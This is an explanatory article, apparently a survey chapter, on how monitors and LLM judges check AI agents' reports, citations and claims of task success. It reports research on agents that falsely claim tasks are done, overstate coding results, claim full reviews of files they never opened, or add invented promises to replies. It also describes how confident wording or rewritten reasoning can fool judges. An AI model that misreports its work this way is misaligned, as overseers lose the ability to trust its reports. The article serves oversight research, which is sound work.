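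Some systems therefore accept near matches. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a tool that judges how original a research paper is and checks its own quotations this way. It splits the texts into words and punctuation marks and calculates

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching pieces and T is the total number in both texts. The tool accepts a quotation if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. "15 of 16 endpoints passed" shares four of its five words with Priya's version, so its similarity is (2 × 4) / 10 = 0.8. If the confidence score were simply this ratio, the tool would accept the wrong number. A threshold that forgives formatting can forgive the one word that matters.

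A word-for-word match doesn't show whether an agent left out important context or added a claim the source didn't make. An agent could write, "Security has cleared the release: Priya confirms that '14 of 16 endpoints passed.'" The quoted words are Priya's, but the agent has cut her request to hold the release and added a conclusion she didn't reach. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports the same problem in medicine, where quotations that passed a word-for-word check fully supported only 36% to 79% of the claims they accompanied, depending on the model.

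A search of the whole transcript can also miss a quotation credited to the wrong person. If Marcus wrote "hold the release", a quotation that credits those words to Priya will pass unless the program searches only her messages. That check is easy to add when the chat records who wrote each message.

A monitor that looks up quotations can't check a paraphrase such as "Priya would prefer to wait". A team could require agents to quote the original words of every request, objection or decision they report. The monitor could then show each matched quotation inside its full message, where a reader would see Priya's request to hold the release.

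## Citations and messages passed between agents

A monitor can look up a quotation only if it has the original message. In many systems, even the agent that writes the report never reads the original. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how three open-source research systems divide the work. A searcher fetches web pages and shortens them by copying passages or writing summaries. A researcher turns the results into notes with citations. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, assembles the notes into the final report.

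Suppose Priya's message passes through a system like this, and the searcher's summary misreports her count as 15 of 16 endpoints. The researcher copies the number into a note with a link to her message, and the orchestrator copies the note into the report. A monitor that compares the report with the researcher's note will find that they match, because both contain the searcher's error.

### Whether the sources support the report

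*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of a report's statements that their cited sources fully support. It is separate from a monitor's recall, or catch rate. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support a statement.

Let φ(sources, s) be 1 if the sources entail statement s, and 0 if they don't. A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and

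φ(all its cited sources together, s) = 1

A citation c is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations manage without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited sources, s) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant.

Suppose a report has four statements. The first cites one page, which supports it. The second cites three pages, two of which support it only when combined, while the other adds nothing. The third statement cites one page, which doesn't support it, and the fourth has no citation. Two of the four statements are supported by their citations, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations help support their statements, so citation precision is 60%.

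A report can have perfect citation recall and precision and still contain subtle misrepresentation. Suppose Priya requested a hold, and a report says only that she preferred one and links to her message. The report scores 100% on both measures because her message entails the weaker claim.

A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and checked each cited page. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but a judge found that the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. This rate also fell as the models searched more. GPT-5.4 dropped from 79% with at most two tool calls to 17% with up to 150, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 80% to 58%.

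These rates are probably too low. Onweller and colleagues judged each citation separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it fails on both, whereas citation recall would judge the pages together. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Both choices could penalize reports that draw on more sources, which may explain part of the decline.

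### Finding the agent that introduced an error

Citation recall can show that a sentence lacks support, but not which agent caused the problem. To find out, Hirsch and colleagues test each agent's sentence against the material that this agent received, and assume for the moment that the material is correct. A judge (GPT-5 mini) runs up to three tests:

1. It extracts every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the agent has hallucinated, meaning that it added something its inputs don't contain.
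2. It removes the passages that have no citation and tests again. If the remaining ones don't support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the agent has left them out. Otherwise the judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence, and tests once more. If these don't support the sentence, its citations are insufficient.

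An error trace starts with a sentence in the final report that fails citation recall, and tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator fails, the trace attributes the error to it and ends. If the orchestrator passes, the trace tests the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continues backward until it finds an agent that fails or reaches a raw web page.

For example, Nvidia's research system AI-Q generated a sentence about the US Space Force's new office for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. The sentence cites three real articles for the claim that public reporting indicates plans to put tracking data from this region into shared databases. None of the articles mentions such a plan.

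The orchestrator passes the first test because the researcher's note includes the claim that the office will put the data into joint databases. It passes the second because the note cites two articles for this claim, and the third because the final sentence cites both. The researcher also passes, because its note restates the searcher's summary and attaches the links that came with it. The searcher fails the first test because its summary contains the commitment to share data but none of the pages it was summarizing do, so the trace ends there and the error is a hallucination.

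Rewriting can also make an inherited error harder to spot. In another AI-Q run, the researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a computer cluster, including commands that don't exist, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to general advice about schedules and kept the citation. A reader could have checked the invented commands by searching the documentation, but the general advice is much harder to disprove.

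### Where the mistakes arose

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 research questions and tested up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The first five rows of the table show the share of tested outputs that contained a mistake.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% (several pages each) | 0.9% (one page each) | 14.9% (one page each) |
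| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which drafts the chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| **Citation recall of the final report** | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| **Final errors traced to the orchestrator** | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

The gap between 3.8% and 62.0% in AI-Q reflects two differences. The copied passages come from one page and the summaries from several, and copying is also easier than summarizing, since a copied passage can fail only by losing its context. MS-Agent's searcher summarizes single pages and made mistakes in only 0.9% of the sentences tested, so using one page at a time does seem to help. TrajectoryKit's searcher does much the same job with a different model and had a rate of 14.9%, so the model matters too.

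In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In one of the citation mistakes, a sentence about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter matched the researcher's note but no longer linked to the letter. The missing link makes the sentence harder to check but not false, so the hallucinations are the more serious problem.

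The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's responsibility. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the trace stops at the orchestrator and never reaches the researcher's error. This could happen often, because AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, and 79% of those mistakes were hallucinations.

The other 15% or so of AI-Q's final errors, and 47% of MS-Agent's, were consistent with the orchestrator's inputs. A monitor that compared the final report only with those inputs would miss all of these errors.

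Human annotators labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the automated evaluator gave the same label to 76% of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 86%. The evaluator's results put the orchestrator's mistake rate at 30.9%, but if all the disagreements went in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 7% or as high as 55%. An error that large is unlikely, since some disagreements probably cancel out and others concern only the type of mistake. The 30.9% is still a rough estimate, and so is the split between hallucinations and citation mistakes, which depends on labeling the type correctly.

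The annotators compared final reports with the orchestrator's inputs, so nobody checked the evaluator's verdicts on searchers or researchers. The gap between 3.8% and 62.0% would remain even if each figure were off by 24 points, but the exact values are uncertain.

Longer traces are less reliable. The evaluator and the annotators agreed on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. If each step of a trace had an independent 75% chance of being right, a trace through three agents would be right 42% of the time (0.75³).

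### Two simple fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with passages copied from the pages the notes cited. The other added a sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
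| Copied passages instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality of the reports. However, each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might show whether the gain is real, but the paper doesn't report one.

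The instruction also seems to have changed the kind of mistake the orchestrator made. Missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, while citation mistakes of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The orchestrator may have sometimes given incomplete citations where it would previously have given none.

### What happens over many edits and handoffs

These research systems pass content through only a few agents. Other experiments in 2026 used much longer chains, with very different results.

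Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked models to make a series of reversible edits. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. After 20 edits, the three best models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or damaged an average of 25% of the content.

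Rare failures that lost at least ten points in one round trip accounted for about 80% of the loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger models mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder for a monitor to catch, because a wrong amount in a ledger is less noticeable than a missing page.

The damage also grew with document length. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 60% on documents of 10,000. Newer models probably do better, since scores rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 72% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

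Laban and colleagues measured damage to documents with a separate program for each of 52 document types. When they instead asked GPT-5.4 to judge how similar two versions were, its ratings explained at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. A general judge is therefore a poor substitute for a program that parses a ledger and compares its entries.

Relaying a message can lose even more detail than editing a document. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 model calls, telling the model each time to share the important parts with the next agent. Only about 9 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but hedges, quotations and percentages disappeared within a few steps.

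The final versions of the relayed texts had about 50 words and still scored 0.78 for similarity to the originals, so a monitor that measured topic similarity might not detect the lost content. Readers in these experiments recalled fewer facts from the relayed texts but rated them as more credible than the originals.

Facts can survive repeated handoffs, though. Zeng (2026, *Faithful, Not Corrective*) gave models a handoff brief with 12 facts and told each one to pass on the complete brief. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived six handoffs in every format tested. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61% and 82% did. The instruction probably explains much of the difference from the news article, since asking a model for the important parts encourages it to drop the rest.

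Agents that relay messages accurately also pass on mistakes. Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. The wrong name survived the remaining three handoffs in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, about as often as the correct name survived in unaltered chains. No format could have fixed the error, because nothing else in the brief identified the real owner.

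Information can also get lost between the orchestrator and the other agents. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator delegates programming work. In one case, the orchestrator didn't pass on the name of the field that would contain a contract for review. The resulting program checked three other field names and never read the contract. Such losses affected 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out details that the orchestrator passed on too late.

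### Checking at each handoff

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested whether checking earlier helps. They built a chain of four agents to write financial reports, then planted 346 wrong numbers after the first agent. In one example, the planted error raises a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates a growth rate from the wrong figure, the third blames supply problems for the increase, and the fourth approves the report without access to the sources.

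A GPT-4o judge, also without sources, flagged 72.0% of the wrong numbers right after they were planted and 50.9% in the final report. Some of this decline may be because later agents left out wrong numbers, so the judge could no longer flag them. In a similar chain with a different model, 39% of the wrong numbers were missing from the final report even without any checking.

Singh and Pawar then used a program to compare the agents' numbers with reference figures. 58.4% of the errors survived when the program ran only at the end, compared with 16.2% when it ran at every handoff. At a handoff, the program could pass corrections to the next agent, but at the end it could only flag errors, so it couldn't reduce the number that survived. The result therefore shows that early correction works, but not that a late check fails to find errors. In about a third of the cases the program caught at handoffs,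 the next agent left out the corrected figure.

### When the evidence itself is wrong

Checks at every handoff work only if the reference they compare against is correct. If somebody has changed Priya's message to read "15 of 16", a monitor that accepts a report of 15 has done its job correctly, because it can test the report only against the evidence it has.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, measured how altered evidence affects two small models from 2024. The models judged public claims, nearly all of them false in the English set, using articles by professional fact-checkers. Shah first removed sentences that gave away the verdict, then damaged the articles in several ways. Changing important details in the sentences closest to the claim was the most harmful.

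Llama 3.1 8B answered "Refuted" for 80% of the 190 claims with the original English evidence and 16.84% with the most heavily edited evidence. Deleting the most relevant sentences reduced this share much less. The model still answered "Refuted" for 56% of the claims at the lighter of two deletion settings.

Most of the drop probably comes from the input rather than the checker. Shah counted only "Refuted" as correct, even if the edited article no longer refuted the claim. In that case, "Not Enough Evidence" or even "Supported" could be the right answer given the model's evidence. The exact share is unknown because the paper doesn't report how many edited articles still refuted their claims.

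Two judge models also rated how well Llama used the evidence it was given. One judge's score fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25 under the heaviest edits. Shah suggests that the judges may have underestimated the damage, but the scores would also make sense if Llama reasoned fairly well from false evidence.

Other failures in the same study do seem to come from the checker itself. With unedited evidence in Romanian, Llama labeled only 18% of claims "Refuted", although 90% of the claims were false. Translating the claims into English raised this to 51%, so the model's weak Romanian probably caused much of the problem.

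A monitor can avoid some bad evidence by reading the tool outputs instead of another agent's notes on them. It also needs the version of each output that the agent saw. Hirsch and colleagues tested reports against the pages saved during each run, because fetching a page again can return different text or none at all.

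## Judges that read a transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded

Checking a report claim by claim can take many model calls, so teams often ask a judge the broader question of whether the agent did what the user asked. The judge reads the request and the steps of the run, then answers "success" or "failure", often with a probability. Developers use these verdicts to compare agents, train them, and find failed runs among thousands that no person reads.

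A judge's verdict tests the main claim in most agents' reports, that the task is done. Yang and colleagues found that 69% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve recent models sets of files to review, and the agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

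*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which judges assessed 292 web-browsing agent runs that experts had already labeled. Each judge received the goal, the text of the final page, and, for each step, the web address, the action, and up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning. The judges didn't get screenshots or the text of earlier pages, so they couldn't detect errors that were visible only there.

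The language-model judges identified only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, but 77% to 89% of the runs they accepted had succeeded. Kev-4B, a small decision model, identified 88% of the successful runs, but only 65% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. All the judges were good at detecting when an agent repeated itself but poor at detecting unwanted side effects.

Accuracy also depends on the combination of model and method. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 runs by agents that operate phones, and no method was best with every model.

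### False success in customer service

Advani studied false success (untrue claims that a task is done) in runs from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a program compares the system's final state with the correct one.

Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of the 9,876 runs. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. If it contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure, the run counted as a false success. If it contained only a phrase such as "I'm unable to", the run counted as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

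False successes made up 13% of the failures by GPT-5.2 and 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking. They were nearly half of all failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result. Being checked might discourage false claims, but one domain isn't enough evidence to rule out other explanations.

Five judge models read about 95 false successes and 105 true successes. Advani tried five prompts with each judge and also gave three of the judges the benchmark's list of correct actions.

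| What the judge read or had to do | AUROC, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Read the full run | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Read the run without the agent's closing message | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Check five criteria before answering | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Read only the user's requests, tool calls and tool outputs | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Go through the run turn by turn | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Read the full run and the correct actions (three judges) | 0.53 to 0.63 |

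Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in every row, with a maximum of 0.64. With so few runs, the 95% interval around that score is roughly 0.56 to 0.72. The best judge was therefore probably better than guessing, but many of the other results are indistinguishable from guessing.

Much simpler programs did better. They count the words and two-word phrases in the agent's closing message and give extra weight to those that are rare across runs. They learn from labeled examples which words and phrases indicate that false success is more or less likely. These classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks not in their training data. One took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

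Advani also compared how many false successes each method would find if people could review only a fixed share of the runs.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes the classifier caught | Classifier flags that were correct | False successes the best judge caught | Judge flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

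### How fair the comparison is

The classifier and the judge seem to have worked on different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in each test set follows from the numbers in the table:

share of false successes = (share of flags that were correct × share of runs flagged) / catch rate

The implied share of runs that are false successes is 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier and 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes and the judge may flag only 10% of runs, even a perfect judge can catch at most 22% of the false successes. The classifier's 72% and the judge's 13% are therefore not directly comparable.

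But correcting for this barely improves the judge's results. Interpolating between its results in the table suggests that, on the classifier's mix of runs, it would catch about 16% of the false successes at a 10% flag rate, and about one flag in nine would be correct. The judge's main problem is that it ranks the runs badly, and a different mix doesn't change that.

The classifier's catch rates are probably too high. Taken together, they imply an AUROC of about 0.91, well above the 0.83 the classifier reached on new tasks. They probably come from an easier test, in which it scored 0.94 because the same tasks could appear in both training and test data.

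The classifiers also learned from labeled runs, while the judges were given no examples. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much better than the best judge's 0.64. Adding 100 labeled runs of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. A classifier could therefore help a team that has already labeled a few hundred of its own agent's runs, but a team without labels would gain little.

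Advani's selection of false successes may also have made the classifiers' task easier. By definition, no false success contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". The true successes were not filtered this way, and some may well contain these phrases, since handing the customer over to a person is sometimes the right outcome. A classifier could then recognize those true successes from the phrase alone, and "I cannot" and "to a human" were among the most useful phrases. Removing the 30 most useful phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, but Advani measured this on the easier test, where other words could identify a task.

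A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, such as payment and music apps. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on how a message is worded. A classifier that read only the sequence of calls reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54.

Every run in this comparison had failed. The agent had recorded a success in 1,425 of them and admitted failure in 454. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time, giving both groups the same score and an AUROC of 0.5. The judges' AUROC of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that they judged completion badly. The classifier instead had to predict in which of these runs the agent would admit failure.

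### Whether confident wording misleads judges

Advani thinks the judges did poorly because they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task is done. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure. That gap alone is weak evidence for this explanation, because an admission of failure is a good reason to think the task isn't done.

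A small follow-up tested the effect more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures to claim success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, or 24%. The word-based classifier was about as robust, changing its verdict on 10 of 50 runs, or 20%.

Confident wording can therefore change a verdict, but it probably doesn't explain most of the judges' errors, because removing the closing message didn't help much. Doing so raised AUROC by at most 0.08 for four of the five judges and slightly lowered it for the fifth. Even without the message, the judges had trouble telling from the tool calls whether the agent had done the right thing.

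Presentation affects language-model judges in other settings too. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models rating job interview answers praised confident answers more often than hedged ones with the same technical content. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting the reasoning in an agent's transcript can also make judges accept more failed runs as successful.

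*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), the largest randomized test of agents' final messages, found no sign that these messages lead judges to accept more failed work. The test used patches (proposed code changes) that 21 coding agents had written for 100 software issues. Judges assessed each patch alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed patches accepted by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The 95% intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 3.5 points.

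Li's judges were mostly newer than Advani's and read the code itself, so the agents' messages may have influenced them less. Li also used the messages as written, without making any of them sound more confident.

### Newer judges and stronger agents

Advani's judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might do better. Li had three recent models judge patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 software issues, and compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed patches, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. The judges could read the issue and the patch but couldn't run any code, which made the task hard.

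Some of those accepted patches may have been correct. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, using the maintainers' solution for comparison, and disagreed with the tests on 23% of them.

On the same issues, the judges' false-acceptance rate was also 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the other half. A team that tests its judge on an older, weaker agent will probably overestimate how many of a newer, stronger agent's failures the judge will catch.

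Li's other test is closer to Advani's because it uses customer-service conversations. Two agents from 2024 produced the 1,240 conversations. Four judges read the company's policy and each full conversation, including the tool calls. Claude Opus 5.5 had a balanced accuracy of about 74%, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash had about 62%, and GPT-6 Sol had 57%. These results can't be compared directly with Advani's 0.64, partly because Li's test included honest failures, which are easier to recognize.

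GPT-6 Sol's score was low because it rejected 79% of the successful conversations, but not all of these rejections were mistakes. The policy says that an agent should not call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. One of the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did this in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of that agent's successful runs. The reference labels don't take the rule into account, because they depend only on the final state of the database. A judge asked whether an agent "succeeded" may therefore apply a different standard from the one used to score the judge.

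### Faults that don't appear in the final reply

Mohammadi avoided this ambiguity by building a small simulated support desk with a fixed correct procedure. A scripted agent handles each refund request by identifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy and checking eligibility. It then pays the refund or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer.

Mohammadi planted one fault in each of 300 copies of correct runs and reran the tools so that their outputs matched the altered calls. The test set also contained 100 runs with no fault. Two judges used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One read only the request and the final reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. The other read the whole run and had to check each step against the procedure.

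The table gives each judge's flag rate and, in parentheses, its paired discrimination, which subtracts the flag rate on the original runs.

| Planted fault (50 runs each) | Judge that read only the reply | Judge that checked each step |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
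| Paid a refund without checking eligibility | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stopped early | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
| No fault (100 runs) | 33% | 0% |

The first four faults don't change the reply, so the first judge received the same text for the faulty run and the original. It still flagged many of these runs because it also flagged many correct replies. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct replies in three kinds of cases that the agent had passed to a person. Two of the faults could be planted only where a refund was due, and those two have the highest flag rates.

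When Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the flag rates on the four hidden faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and the paired discrimination was still zero.

The judge had to see every step to catch the hidden faults, but its instructions mattered too. When it read all the steps but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on those faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69. It still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups.

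### Invented promises in the reply

The invented promises are the closest of these faults to subtle misrepresentation. In these runs the agent followed the procedure correctly, then added a sentence to its reply claiming an action it hadn't taken, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The judge that checked each step missed 41 of the 50.

The judge's few catches depended heavily on the wording. Mohammadi used four sentences, and the judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher in all eight runs, but it caught only one of the 42 runs that used the other three. In a run with the subscription sentence, the judge checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92, even though no tool output mentioned a subscription.

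In 39 of the 41 misses, the judge's explanation covered the reply, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. So the judge often processed the sentence without comparing it with the tool outputs, even though it was instructed that a reply may assert only what those outputs support. Taking a majority vote over three judgments of each run didn't help, because most misses occurred in all three. A monitor could instead check each claim in the reply separately, but Mohammadi didn't test that.

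These results come from one fairly small model and runs of about six steps in a very simple environment. A larger model might check the reply better. Zero false alarms in 100 clean runs is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. An even smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its catch rate was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero.

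Planted faults were again easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 handle 60 refund requests itself, and a rule-based program found that it had stopped too early in 13 of them. The judge that checked each step flagged only six of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In all seven runs the judge passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if the case were resolved. The planted early stops all ended with a promise to get back to the customer, which made it obvious that the work wasn't finished.

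### An ordering agent in use

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated judge scored every test conversation, and a separate release gate decided whether it passed. People then read the same conversations in full. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, two of which the automated system had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had flagged none of the conversations.

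These figures measure the gate, which never used the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, none of which stopped a conversation from passing. Of these notes, 114 described something wrong with the order confirmation or the contents of the cart.

These notes were hard to use even for a person because the scoring guide had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. Of the 30 recurring problems that people had confirmed across all batches, half, such as losing track of the cart or ignoring an allergy, fit none of the three categories.

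Many of the missed defects involve several turns. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's final message can look fine, so to find the problem a judge has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge the state of the cart before and after each turn, adding the missing categories and letting them block a release, but they haven't tested any of these changes.

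Nobody checked whether the judge's notes were right, so connecting them to the gate might have caused many false alarms. Two people read 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). The judge had written notes on 57% of conversations. If the 80 were typical, many of its notes must have been wrong or about things too minor for a careful reader to record.

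The conversations were also generated for testing, with extra weight on difficult situations such as cancellations and complicated diets. Real customers would probably cause fewer defects that depend on several turns, so the gate might miss a smaller share of defects in ordinary use.

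## Testing an agent's report against its own record

A monitor can more easily check whether an agent did what its report describes than judge overall success, which requires first working out what the right outcome was. The transcript is often enough to check the report, because it contains the commands the agent ran and the results the tools returned.

### From a claim to its evidence

This kind of monitor extracts each claim about the agent's work and looks for the tool call or output that would establish it. It then checks whether this evidence concerns the same object, version and scope as the claim. It returns a verdict with the evidence attached, so a person can read the evidence instead of trusting the verdict.

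A later test command with output showing two passes would be the evidence for the invented check in the report on Priya's message ("I re-ran the two failing endpoints and both now pass"). If the transcript contained such a command, the monitor would still have to check that it tested the same two endpoints (the object) on the current build (the version), and tested them fully rather than just confirming that they respond (the scope).

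Coding agents get all three wrong, as Yang and colleagues show with examples from real sessions:

- **Object:** A user wanted an error message to appear on one card in an interface. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page and reported that the card would now show the message.
- **Version:** An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check it relied on described an older version.
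- **Scope:** An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. It told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung.

Each of these agents had made a real edit or run a real check, so a monitor that verified only that the work took place would have passed all three reports.

### What code can decide

Code can answer some of these questions without a language model. The table shows which checks code can do and which need a model for five claims an agent might make about the release.

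| Claim in the report | What code can check | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the endpoint tests." | Whether the command ran and finished without an error | Whether that command tests these endpoints |
| "I re-ran them after the fix." | Whether the test came after the edit | Whether that edit was the fix |
| "14 of 16 passed." | Whether the test output contains those numbers | Whether the output is from the right test |
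| "I reviewed all 12 configuration files." | Whether text from each file reached the agent | Whether "reviewed" implies a full reading |
| "The release is ready." | Very little | Nearly everything |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor called Sauron that divides the work in a similar way. A model proposes a claim about the run and points to the evidence. Code then checks whether a tool call happened, which of two events came first, what value the system stores, or whether a file exists. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage.

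Code checks can also be too lenient. When Sauron compares free text with a stored value, the check passes if the expected words appear anywhere in that value. So "Hold the release" would match Priya's full request, even though it leaves out her condition.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft built a detector for false or unsupported claims in coding agents' reports. To learn what such claims look like, they collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. The researchers sorted 339 claims into four categories, and some fit more than one.

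| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing a change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" from output that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
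| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was already in a set of changes that had been merged before the fix existed |

Only 11 of the 339 claims misreported a quantity, and three credited information to the wrong source. These errors may be more common than that, because the collection contains only problems that a user noticed, and a slightly wrong number is easy to overlook.

FaithDetector is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on these categories. It reads a report and the transcript up to that point, picks out the checkable claims and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons. It doesn't see what the user said afterwards. For comparison, the same model received the same material with only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

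The test used a separate random sample of SWE-chat reports. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% (421 of 484) | 59.7% (289 of 484) |
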